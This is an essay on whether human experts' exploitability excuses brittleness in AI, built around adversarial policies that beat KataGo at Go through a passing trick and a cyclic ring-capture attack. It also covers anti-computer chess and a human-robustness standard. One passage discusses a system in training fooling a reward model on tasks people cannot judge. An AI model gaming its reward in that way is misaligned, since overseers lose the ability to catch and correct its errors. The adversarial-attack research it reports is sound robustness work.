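# Does the exploitability of human experts excuse brittleness in capable AI?

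## What exploitability means, and the Go result behind the comparison

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Computer programs have played it better than any person for about a decade. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, date the change to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Later programs are even stronger. In 2022, researchers found a simple trick that beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and an amateur learned the trick and won with it on his own. Such a program is brittle, meaning that it performs well in ordinary conditions but fails badly on inputs chosen to make it fail.

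A common response to brittleness in capable AI is that human experts are exploitable too. Chess champions lose to openings that an opponent prepared at home, and careful accountants pay forged invoices. The parity argument is that exploitability in a machine is therefore unremarkable. To judge this argument, we need a definite meaning for "exploitable" and some detail about what happened in the Go games.

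### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a player or system does against typical opponents or inputs. Worst-case performance is how well it does against those it handles worst. Tournament results and ratings mostly reflect the average case, since they depend on which opponents took part. In game theory, exploitability is a measure of worst-case performance.

It has an exact definition for two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a value, an average payoff that a perfect player can guarantee against any opponent at all. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to games played over many moves, such as chess and Go. Write v* for that value and π for the fixed strategy of some imperfect player. Among all possible opponents, the "best response" to π is the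 one that holds π to its lowest average payoff. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure the gap between the two:

exploitability of π = v* − (what π earns against its best response)

Where the two sides of a game differ, as in Go, where Black moves first, they average the gap over both sides.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The value of the game is 0, because a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose another player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

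| Opponent | Player wins | Player loses | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | 1/2 | 1/4 | +0.25 |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response, so this player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 points a round. Against random opponents the same player breaks even, so a league of them would never reveal the flaw. A league of opponents who favor scissors would make the player look strong. Conversely, as Timbers and colleagues point out, the perfectly balanced player, whose exploitability is zero, only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although that person is very easy to beat.

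Nobody can do this calculation for Go, because finding the exact best response means working through the whole tree of possible games, and Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. Researchers instead train an opponent to beat one particular player and measure how often it wins. That win rate is a lower bound on the player's exploitability, since the best possible opponent would win at least as often.

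Exploitability is also a coarse measure in games without luck or hidden information, because a program that always gives the same answer to the same position either has a losing line or doesn't. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one such line has the same maximum exploitability as a program that always resigns. They therefore also ask how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. Human champions presumably do no better by the strict measure, since a perfect player would beat them nearly every time. So the claim that human experts are exploitable too is almost trivially true, but it leaves open how weak an opponent can be and still win, and how hard the winning trick is to find.

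### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo has two parts, which its creator David Wu describes in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. One is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings the program learns from data. Given a board position, the network produces a list of plausible next moves with a probability for each, and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The other part is a tree search, which does roughly what a human player does when reading ahead:

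1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of possible moves and replies.
2. At each of its own turns along that line it takes the move with the highest value of V + α · P · √N / (1 + n). V is the average winning estimate of the positions it has already examined beyond that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of positions examined beyond it, N is the total for all the moves available at that point, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the network recommends and the search has barely examined. At the opponent's turns the program reverses the preference and follows the move that looks worst for itself.
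3. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, the program has the network evaluate it, adds it, and updates the averages along the line.
4. After repeating this a set number of times, it generally plays the move to which the search has returned most often.

Go programmers call the number of repetitions "visits", and more visits mean stronger play. KataGo also uses search to learn. It plays huge numbers of games against itself, and because the network plays better with search than alone, the program can train the network to predict the moves chosen by search and the winner of each game. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the process repeats. The training data therefore consists of positions from KataGo's games against itself.

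Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo's network plays at the level of a weak professional without search, that KataGo passes the best humans somewhere above 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits it is rated more than 600 points above the top-ranked human. They assume that playing strength is transitive at high levels, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary play, but their own attack violates it.

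### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail, and it need not be good play in general. Earlier work had produced such policies against simulated robots with less than human skill. Wang and colleagues wanted a victim that was far better than people, in a game where every opponent is already trying to win, so that training would already have exposed the easy weaknesses.

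In the game, their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It also had access to a copy of KataGo that never changed. The researchers could give this copy any position and see its answer, but they did not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can download or run a program has this much access to it.

The training resembled KataGo's own, with three changes. First, the adversary played against the frozen copy instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and its own network for its own moves. Third, the researchers trained it against progressively stronger opponents, because a beginner that started from random play would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo, moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed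 a threshold, and finished against the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

The adversary's first exploit relied on passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo passed in reply, and the automatic scoring rules then denied KataGo its territory because enemy stones were still standing in it. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. Go players were unimpressed, since two humans would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and given KataGo the win. Timbers and colleagues had attached the same caveat to their own exploit against a version of the program AlphaZero, which also depended on scoring at the end of the game. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and lost under them. Still,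 they wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new adversary found an exploit that the scoring dispute cannot explain.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attack uses this rule against a group that forms a ring.

1. The attacker sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a loop around the group.
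2. The attacker surrounds the loop in turn from the outside, often quite loosely.
3. The attacker closes in until the loop cannot escape. KataGo usually has several chances to save its stones and plays elsewhere, because its network misjudges groups of this shape.
4. Throughout, the attacker holds enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game. It then collapses, often a single move before the capture. The Go expert on the team judged that a human would easily see the trap and avoid it.

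Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, which used only 600 visits per move, against KataGo at several levels of search. They report results for both the patched and the original program, so the capture does not depend on a side effect of the patch.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
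| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The 97.3% win rate against KataGo can be converted into the exploitability measure defined above. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, perfect play guarantees half a point per game, averaged over the two colours. KataGo averaged 0.027. If the colours were evenly split, its exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

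More search does help KataGo, as the lower rows suggest. The last figure comes from only fifty games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little under 60% to a little over 80%. Even the low end would be remarkable against a program that searches 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo, at 1 million visits, had given up its last chance to win, and let it search each one with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

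### A novice beats the adversary

The researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that they had simply trained a better Go player. That would have been a feat, since they had used about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, but it would have been a different finding. So they looked for a loop in who beats whom, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary twice and won both games, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points each time. The team then put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices, who beat the adversary. One weakness in this test is that the adversary's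 search still predicted KataGo's replies when it was playing a human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the human would have changed much, because their adversaries did poorly even against other versions of KataGo, but they did not train one to check.

A human can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer assistance. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. In the remaining game, according to the project's *Human games* page, he captured the ring but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, and he beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine needed the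 adversary's games to learn the attack, which the adversary had found after about a million training games.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024), Wu, the program's creator, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research, now prefers the term "typically superhuman".

Wang's two wins show that this trick does not work on a person. They don't rule out a comparably severe trick that would, and the parity argument starts from that gap in the evidence. Nobody has been able to search for such a trick by copying a Go champion, keeping the copy fixed, and training an opponent against it for a million games.

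### The parity argument in premises

One commenter in the 2023 forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* made the point with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Suppose you queried a perfect simulator of Carlsen millions of times to train an opponent against him, then won using what the training had found. The commenter thought it borderline whether you would have beaten him at all, and assumed that the training would find a way to win. Another commenter expected Carlsen to have an answer ready for an opening trick found by computer.

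Timbers and colleagues point out that nearly every imperfect player, good or bad, is exploitable in the strict sense. So the usual argument, that the Go result is unremarkable because humans are exploitable too, doesn't establish its conclusion as it stands. To do that, it needs something like the following.

1. Human experts are exploitable. For any of them, some strategy would win far more often than the general skill of the person using it would suggest.
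2. They are exploitable to about the same degree as capable AI systems. Comparable tricks work on both, about equally often.
3. An exploit against an AI system is no cheaper to find than one against a person, and it does not go on working for longer.
4. A successful exploit does no more damage when the victim is an AI system than when it is a person.
5. People are right to rely on human experts despite their exploitability, and whatever makes this reasonable is available for AI systems too.

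Conclusion: the exploitability of a capable AI system is unremarkable, and gives no more reason for distrust than a human expert's does.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 2 is disputed because people and machines may not fall for the same tricks equally often. The Go evidence, as far as it goes, suggests that they don't, since the passing trick and the cyclic attack each beat KataGo and each failed against a novice. Premise 3 is disputed because KataGo's opponents could practise against a frozen copy of it, which no human champion's opponents can do, and because a person who loses to a trick can learn from it before the next game.

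Premise 4 matters little in a board game, but a good deal when thousands of identical copies of one system share a weakness and act quickly. Premise 5 raises the question of how much of our trust in experts is really trust in the second signatures, audits and liability rules around them. Someone could also accept all five premises but deny that the conclusion follows, holding that a weakness common to people and machines is too dangerous for certain jobs, whoever does them.

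## The case that human weakness makes AI weakness unremarkable

In February 2023, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, started a forum thread about the Go result titled *Human Beats SOTA Go AI by Learning an Adversarial Policy* ("SOTA" means state-of-the-art). She was surprised that a person could learn the trick without enormous effort, though not that researchers could train a program to beat KataGo. She could believe that some bizarre sequence of moves would defeat a Go professional by, say, causing a seizure, but she doubted that another human could easily learn to play it. So she took the result as some evidence that current machine learning lacks something important that human minds have.

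Several people who replied thought she was underestimating how easy humans are to fool. One wrote that optical illusions exploit human perception and that people readily learn to produce them. Stage magicians make a living by deceiving the senses. Others mentioned con artists, shoplifters and cult recruiters, and one added that victims don't always learn, since some stay in abusive relationships after years of harm. They also argued that the absence of a known trick against Go champions is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has run an optimiser against a human mind as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

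Kosoy answered that people have always had strong incentives to find such tricks. Yet she knew of no magician who could win at Go purely by playing odd moves that confuse the opponent, and no army that uses stage magic as a weapon, except perhaps camouflage. She granted that this might only be because brains are hard to experiment on.

The examples support the claim that people are exploitable, but her answer seems right that they give little evidence about whether comparable tricks work on experts inside their own field. A magician works on the audience's eyesight and attention, and a con artist can lie about the whole situation. KataGo's opponent can only make legal moves, in a game that KataGo has practised far more than any human.

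Another reply applied Kosoy's reasoning to humans. A simple chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the results with a mediocre formula consistently beats humans, and they can't learn to beat it. The commenter asked whether this shows that humans lack general intelligence, and suggested that different kinds of mind may have different blind spots. This is a good objection to treating one strange failure as proof that a system isn't intelligent. It does less to make KataGo's failure look ordinary, because the chess program wins by playing better chess than humans do, whereas KataGo lost to an adversary that novices can beat.

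### Who found the result obvious

In the comments on Gleave and colleagues' article, Adam Gleave recalled that a number of people had told him at the start of the project that he was wasting his time. About half thought he was extremely unlikely to find the kind of vulnerability he was looking for. The other half thought such vulnerabilities obviously existed, so there was no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident. The even split is only Gleave's recollection, since he did not survey people beforehand and later wished he had.

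He thought it highly likely that flaws existed, because other machine-learning systems have them, but he didn't know how hard they would be to find. An attack had to beat KataGo's tree search as well as its network, and unlimited search would eventually find the right move. There was also evidence that training on more data makes image classifiers harder to fool. After patching the passing trick, the team doubted that their method could beat the stronger KataGo and considered cancelling the training run, but they let it continue because they had idle chips. A few days later the adversary found a strategy that worked, and its win rate jumped.

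The people who called the result obvious were right that a flaw existed, but the researchers who found it nearly gave up. One commenter had better grounds than most for being unsurprised, having helped find a way to exploit AlphaZero's method at Connect Four in 2018. Someone in the same discussion also warned about hindsight, pointing out that many people asked in 2015 would have predicted that such attacks would work on image classifiers but fail against a vastly superhuman Go program.

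Someone can find the Go result unsurprising because of the Connect Four project and the failures of image classifiers, without comparing machines to people at all. They can expect such flaws everywhere in machine learning and still think them serious.

### Preparing for one opponent

Expert games support the parity view better than magic tricks do, because strong players have long prepared for particular opponents. A participant in the forum discussion that produced the Magnus Carlsen example argued that searching for KataGo's flaw was not fundamentally different from ordinary chess preparation. Anyone due to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use any refutation of his favourite openings that it found. We wouldn't then say that the computer had beaten Carlsen, just as we wouldn't credit the win to a friend or an opening book that had supplied the idea. Nobody can memorise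 every possible line, so the player needs a general idea that also works in unfamiliar positions, which chess players would call a tactic or a strategy.

Pelrine's use of the cyclic attack fits this description well. But the same participant conceded that they did not expect Carlsen to have any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. They expected that even if a computer found a comprehensible pattern of mistakes in his play, only another elite grandmaster could take advantage of it.

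Championship chess supports the argument that even the best human experts have exploitable weaknesses, but also the concession that exploiting them can take great skill. Vladimir Kramnik took the world title from Garry Kasparov in 2000, partly by preparing the Berlin Defence, a solid and then unfashionable opening that often leads to an early exchange of queens. It kept Kasparov out of the sharp attacking positions where he was most dangerous, and Kasparov did not win a game in the match. But Kramnik was already one of the best players in the world, and a club player who had memorised the same opening would still have lost.

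Developers of machines have also prepared for human opponents. Before IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, its team could study hundreds of his games, while he complained that IBM denied him access to the computer's recent ones. The rules also let the developers modify the program between games, and they said they did this to fix weaknesses exposed during the match.

### How people used to beat chess computers

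In the 1990s and early 2000s, chess programs were strong but still beatable, and some players specialised in "anti-computer" chess, which exploited the way these programs chose their moves.

A typical program looked ahead a limited number of half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), then scored each resulting position with a formula that counted things like extra pieces, control of the centre, king safety and the arrangement of the pawns. It could not take into account anything that happened after the last half-move, a limitation programmers call the horizon effect. If a program looked ten half-moves ahead and a human's plan needed twelve to twenty to work, the program would play as if there were no threat.

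The recommended approach was therefore to play quietly and build a small advantage that would matter much later, such as a pawn that becomes unstoppable in the endgame. Short-term traps were useless, because the program could see them coming. It also helped to keep pieces on the board. A rough calculation shows why. If a program has b moves to consider at each turn and skips irrelevant lines as efficiently as possible, it needs to examine about b^(d/2) positions to look d half-moves ahead. With a budget of N positions, the depth it can reach is then about

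d ≈ 2 · log N / log b

A search of a billion positions reaches a depth of 11.7 half-moves if each turn offers 35 possible moves, and 15.3 if exchanges of pieces reduce the choice to 15. Faster hardware increases the search depth only slowly, since at 35 moves per turn each additional half-move multiplies the work by about six.

Another tactic was to play unusual moves early, so that the program could no longer use its opening book, a stored library of good opening moves, and had to start calculating for itself. Kasparov tried this in 1997 with the rare Mieses Opening and used similar ideas in other games of the match, but they also took him away from his own strengths. "I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess," he wrote. Leaving the book early was generally ineffective in tournaments between humans and computers.

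Playing for slow advantages worked better. In October 2002, Kramnik, by then world champion, played eight games in Bahrain against the program Deep Fritz 7. He drew the first game, then won the second and third by building advantages that lay too far ahead for the program to calculate. He drew the fourth and lost the fifth through a blunder. In the sixth he gave up a piece to launch an attack, the kind of play computers of the time handled best, and resigned in a position that later analysis suggests he could have drawn. The last two games were draws, making the final score 4–4. The conditions favoured Kramnik, since the developers had frozen the program beforehand and he had practised against a copy for several months. If a game went past 56 moves, he could also adjourn overnight and analyse the position with that copy.

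In this match, a human exploited a machine. The match supports the parity view only by showing that top chess players routinely tailored their play to their opponents, and that nobody thought Deep Fritz worthless for being vulnerable to this. It does not show that human experts have a comparable weakness. Kramnik's two losses show that human experts make mistakes, but they came from a blunder and a misjudged attack, and Deep Fritz had not aimed at any known flaw in his play.

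### Why the chess weakness faded

The tactics stopped working as programs improved. At the annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where humans played only computers, the humans took 56% of the points in 1990 and 46% in 1996, although the human field had become stronger. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. A year later Kramnik played a newer version of Deep Fritz. He again received a copy to test and steered for quiet positions in the first five games. He drew four games and lost two, one after overlooking a checkmate on the next move.

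Faster computers can't account for all of this. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in 1997. Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone in 2009, examined fewer than 20,000 a second and still played at a higher level. By the formula above, the phone should have searched about five half-moves less deeply. The newer program must have made up the difference by evaluating positions better and searching more selectively.

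The cyclic attack on KataGo has not faded in the same way. The chess weakness came from the limit on search, so deeper search helped remove it. KataGo's weakness lies in how its network evaluates certain positions, and even a billion visits did not overcome it in the positions the researchers tested. In five games published on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo used a million visits per move and still lost heavily, by between 97.5 and 189.5 points.

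Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks that the network counts a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours. This works for groups that branch like a tree, but if a group forms a ring, a total can travel all the way around and include the same liberties again, making a doomed group look safe. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training would have done little to correct the method. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

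He linked the problem partly to convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points. But *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. It also reports that versions of KataGo with added defences resisted the original adversary but lost to new ones.

Other Go weaknesses have followed the chess pattern more closely. Programs used to misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and they mishandled a complicated opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. Developers built countermeasures for both, and neither now wins consistently against top programs. The cyclic attack has survived for a few years, but that doesn't prove it is permanent, since anti-computer chess also took many years to disappear. Still, because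 the attack has survived, anyone who argues that developers fixed similar weaknesses in chess programs needs a reason to expect the same remedy to work here.

### Engines that give grandmasters a head start

To support the parity argument directly, we need cases in which skilled humans are the ones exploited. Chess odds matches are one candidate. A player who gives odds starts at a disadvantage, for instance without a pawn or a knight.

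Engines have been giving odds to grandmasters since at least 2007, with mixed results. Rybka beat Jaan Ehlvest after giving him an extra pawn. In 2008 it narrowly lost to Vadim Milov, then ranked 28th in the world, in games where he received either a pawn and the first move or a rook against a lesser piece. In 2020, Komodo gave a knight to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1, although most commentators had favoured Komodo.

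An engine that assumes perfect replies is badly suited to giving odds. Suppose it is a knight down against a grandmaster and has two moves to choose from. The first exchanges queens and leads to a simple position, which the grandmaster will fail to win one time in ten. The second creates complications in which only one reply wins, and the grandmaster will miss that reply three times in ten. If we assume for simplicity that the engine wins after any such mistake, the first move scores 0.1 on average and the second 0.3. But both moves lose against perfect replies, so the engine has no basis for preferring the second unless it has some model of the mistakes people make.

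Such models now exist. Maia, a chess program that learned from millions of human games online, correctly predicts about half the moves that players of a given rating make. Developers have also adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, to start games without a knight, a rook or a queen. These versions, which they have put online since 2024, use settings that assume a fallible opponent. The version that starts without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games.

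A grandmaster with an extra knight should win against anyone, so grandmasters' losses to Leela at those odds show how far elite humans are from perfect play. That supports the parity argument's first premise, which was hardly in doubt. Leela wins by being much stronger in general and by choosing positions in which its strength counts, so the losses don't reveal a simple exploit. Leela was the stronger player giving a head start, whereas Pelrine was weaker than JBXKata005 and could still beat it after giving it nine stones because he knew one specific flaw.

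### Experts who stop looking

The *Einstellung* effect is a closer human parallel. It occurs when the first idea that comes to mind prevents someone from finding a better one. In 2008 the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet published experiments on it with expert chess players.

Researchers gave chess players positions with two solutions, a familiar checkmating pattern and a shorter but less familiar checkmate, and asked them to find the shortest win. Many strong players found the familiar pattern and missed the shorter checkmate. When the researchers used a nearly identical position in which the familiar pattern no longer worked, players of similar strength found the shorter checkmate, so a lack of ability could not explain the failure.

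A familiar but inferior solution reduced chess experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. That is around 600 points on the usual chess rating scale, and a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% of the available points. This conversion is only illustrative, since the experiments measured problem-solving and not results in games.

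The researchers also tracked eye movements to find out what the players were doing wrong. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

These experiments are probably the best evidence for the parity view in expert games. They show that skilled people have a reproducible blind spot in their own field, in positions that someone else designed to cause it. The blind spot also comes from the learning that makes them experts. KataGo's weakness may have a similar origin, if Wu is right that its network learned a shortcut that works in nearly every ordinary game.

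The consequences were much milder, though. A player who misses a three-move checkmate and plays a longer one still wins. Stronger players were also less likely to miss the shorter solution, and nobody has turned this blind spot into a strategy that lets a beginner beat a grandmaster. So the experiments support the claim that experts have exploitable blind spots, but not that these are about as severe as KataGo's.

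### Exploitable minds that still function

Holders of the parity view often also argue that because people function well despite being exploitable, exploitability can't be much of an obstacle to functioning well. This argument doesn't require human and AI blind spots to be equally bad. A commenter in Kosoy's thread summarised the usual version for AI as saying that, to "take over the world", a system needs only some resistance to attackers who can't inspect its inner workings, and doesn't need to withstand those who can. Kosoy replied that the weakness is inconclusive evidence that deep learning is worse than human intelligence in some way that would also show up elsewhere. She said she hadn't claimed a direct link between the weakness and the ability to take over.

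The further claim does refute one inference, from "this system can be tricked" to "this system isn't really capable". KataGo is itself a counterexample, since it plays better than any professional who doesn't know about its flaw. Exploitability also shouldn't reassure safety researchers, since an AI system with serious blind spots could still be powerful enough to do harm.

But it doesn't follow that we can rely on any particular exploitable system. When we say that people function well, we mean under the conditions in which they live and work. Those conditions include how often anyone tries to trick them, how much effort an attempt takes, and who is there to notice. An AI system might face quite different conditions in the same job.

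Commenters on Gleave and colleagues' article disagreed about how much exploitability matters when one AI system is used to train another. Developers often train an AI system using a second one, called a reward model, which learns from human judgements and scores the first system's outputs. If the reward model is exploitable, the system in training can learn to get high scores by fooling it instead of doing the task. One commenter argued that this matters less than it seems, because people will notice the bad outputs and label them as bad, and the reward model will learn from the correction. Training would then need more human feedback, but it would still work.

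Gleave mostly agreed about the ordinary case. At worst, he thought, the system would go from one exploit to the next without settling down, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He also thought the need for extra feedback could be a much bigger problem than the commenter expected. He disagreed more sharply about tasks too complex for people to judge, where a person looking at the output can't tell that it exploits the reward model and so never provides the correction.

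## The case that the comparison excuses too much

Critics of the parity argument can accept that experts make serious mistakes and still object that KataGo's mistake is of a worse kind. KataGo loses a huge group because it misses a threat that an amateur would see and could easily stop. Human experts, on this view, usually fall for deception because the task is hard or the evidence is false. An accountant who pays a forged invoice may have read every line of it correctly. In Go, both players can see the whole board, and neither can falsify it.

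As stated, this contrast is too generous to experts. In 2006, Kramnik overlooked a checkmate on the next move that most club players would probably have noticed if asked to check. But Deep Fritz had no method for causing that mistake, whereas Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a Go program using a method for making it lose its stones.

### Blunders that a person would avoid

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of objection into a standard. They call a Go program human-robust if nobody can get it to make game-losing blunders that a human would not make.

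Under their exact definition, a program is not human-robust if there are moments in a game when a person of ordinary skill, choosing the move in its place, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. An observer who knows everything about the game picks these moments but gives the person no hint of what will happen later.

The term "ordinary skill" in this definition comes from patent law and describes someone with normal knowledge of a field who isn't a genius. Researchers can set a higher standard, such as professionals or world champions. The observer chooses the moments because the person would otherwise have to guess where the program is about to fail or outplay it for the whole game. The word "consistently" excludes lucky guesses.

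The word "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. Some beginners rush to capture stones that cannot escape. This wastes moves, but it may happen to remove stones that an attacker needs. Once these beginners learn that the captures are unnecessary, they stop making them and lose the protection.

The definition also applies only to a stated set of opponents. Otherwise no program could pass, because one could imagine an opponent that beats every program but resigns as soon as it detects a human. For Go, Tseng and colleagues consider opponents that someone could train with reasonable computing power and access to a copy of the program.

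No program the researchers tested meets even the weakest version of the standard. They judge that an amateur could find the right defence virtually 100% of the time. Against the cyclic attack, the amateur only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring, which is easy because the small group has few liberties and cannot be defended.

The researchers found other blunders. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones. It plays as if it could take a stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids this, and one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. Another attack leads a specially hardened version of KataGo to fill its own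 last liberty when many captures are available elsewhere. A human can avoid the first blunder by not offering the stones, and the second by playing almost anywhere else.

Tseng and colleagues argue that this standard matters in practice because replacing a person with a human-robust system won't create weaknesses that the person didn't have. The standard is also easy to test, since a program fails it if a person could reliably have rescued even one type of game that the program loses.

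But this standard leaves out the many mistakes that professionals make and KataGo avoids. Kramnik would also fail it if it were applied strictly to people, because a club player could have avoided his losing move in 2006. The standard does show that KataGo has a weakness that ordinary players lack, which contradicts the parity argument's claim that comparable tricks work on both. It doesn't show that KataGo is the worse choice overall, which depends partly on how easily an opponent can exploit the weakness.

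### Why a strong program might miscount a ring

It seems odd that such a strong program misjudges something so simple. If Wu is right that the network counts some of a ring's liberties more than once, it learned a shortcut that nearly always gives the same answer as a correct count, but never learned what a liberty count is.

1. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer can pass information only between neighbouring points. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. Information about one end of a large group needs dozens of steps to reach the other end.
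2. At each stone, the network adds the liberties next to that stone to the count arriving from one side, and passes the sum on to the other side. If a count of three arrives from the east and the stone has one liberty of its own, a count of four goes west.
3. In a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, each liberty elsewhere in the group lies in only one direction from any given stone. Adding up the counts from all directions gives the right total.
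4. In a ring, the same liberty lies in both directions, and a count can travel all the way round and back to its starting point. Unless it carries some record of where it has been, the network adds the same liberties again.

Suppose a network counts liberties by passing counts from stone to stone, and a group of 20 stones has three liberties. If the group forms a line, a stone that touches none of them might receive a count of two from the east and one from the west, which makes three. If the group forms a ring, both counts include all three liberties after one trip around it, so the total is six. After a second trip it is 12. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks of layers, enough for two trips even if a count moved only one stone per block. The real network is surely messier, but the example shows how a group close to capture could look safe.

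Wu also explains why training would not have corrected the mistake. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, each counted once. To count them correctly, the network has to keep track of which points it has already counted. The running total needs no such record, so it is easier to learn. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected points and forget to mark the ones already visited. Such code works only if the connections contain no loops.

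Small rings cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are common in games. But large rings that are open to capture are so rare, Wu says, that a notable case in top professional play comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. If the shortcut fails in under 0.1% of games, the network gains little from learning anything more complicated.

There is some evidence for this account. One sceptic argued that miscounting could not fully explain the failure, because KataGo can solve other problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that in many of the problem positions, the error disappears if you edit the board to break the ring, even if the inner group remains trapped. The rarity of rings seems to matter too. The project began playing a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's practice games from positions that already contained rings,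 and within two months the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically.

This evidence is still indirect, since nobody has found the running total inside the network. Wu's confidence of over 70% applies only to the broad claim that convolutional networks and scarce data are the main reasons for the failure.

### The transformer test

Wu partly blamed convolutional networks, which have to pass information across the board from neighbour to neighbour. That explanation can be tested with a vision transformer, in which a layer can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. Wu said at the time that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

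To find out, Tseng and colleagues trained one, keeping the rest of KataGo's method much the same. They used only games that the new program played against itself, so that it could not pick up the flaw by imitating older programs. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computing power, but with 32,768 visits per move, they estimate that it played at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

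The transformer was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. An adversary trained further against it won 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits per move. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits per move. That rate is low, but this adversary plays like a beginner and should win almost no games against a strong program. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where information has less distance to travel.

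Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, though they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They also mention a program that combines the two designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). The program was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

These results count against about half of Wu's explanation. The failure doesn't require a convolutional network, although KataGo's own errors may still arise from passing counts between neighbours. The other half remains plausible, because a transformer that learns from its own games will also see very few vulnerable rings and could learn a different shortcut that fails on them. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself has little incentive to explore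 and can settle on a faulty way of judging groups if no opponent exploits it.

Critics think this makes the Go result more serious. If the flaw came from convolution, developers could hope to remove it by changing the network, but it now looks more like a product of the training method that most of the strongest Go programs share. A human beginner learns from the rules what a liberty is and can count liberties around a shape they have never seen. Tseng and colleagues found that programs trained to resist some rings still misjudged others, although the differences between the rings were subtle to a human and did not make them harder to defend.

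### The cashier who would ask the boss

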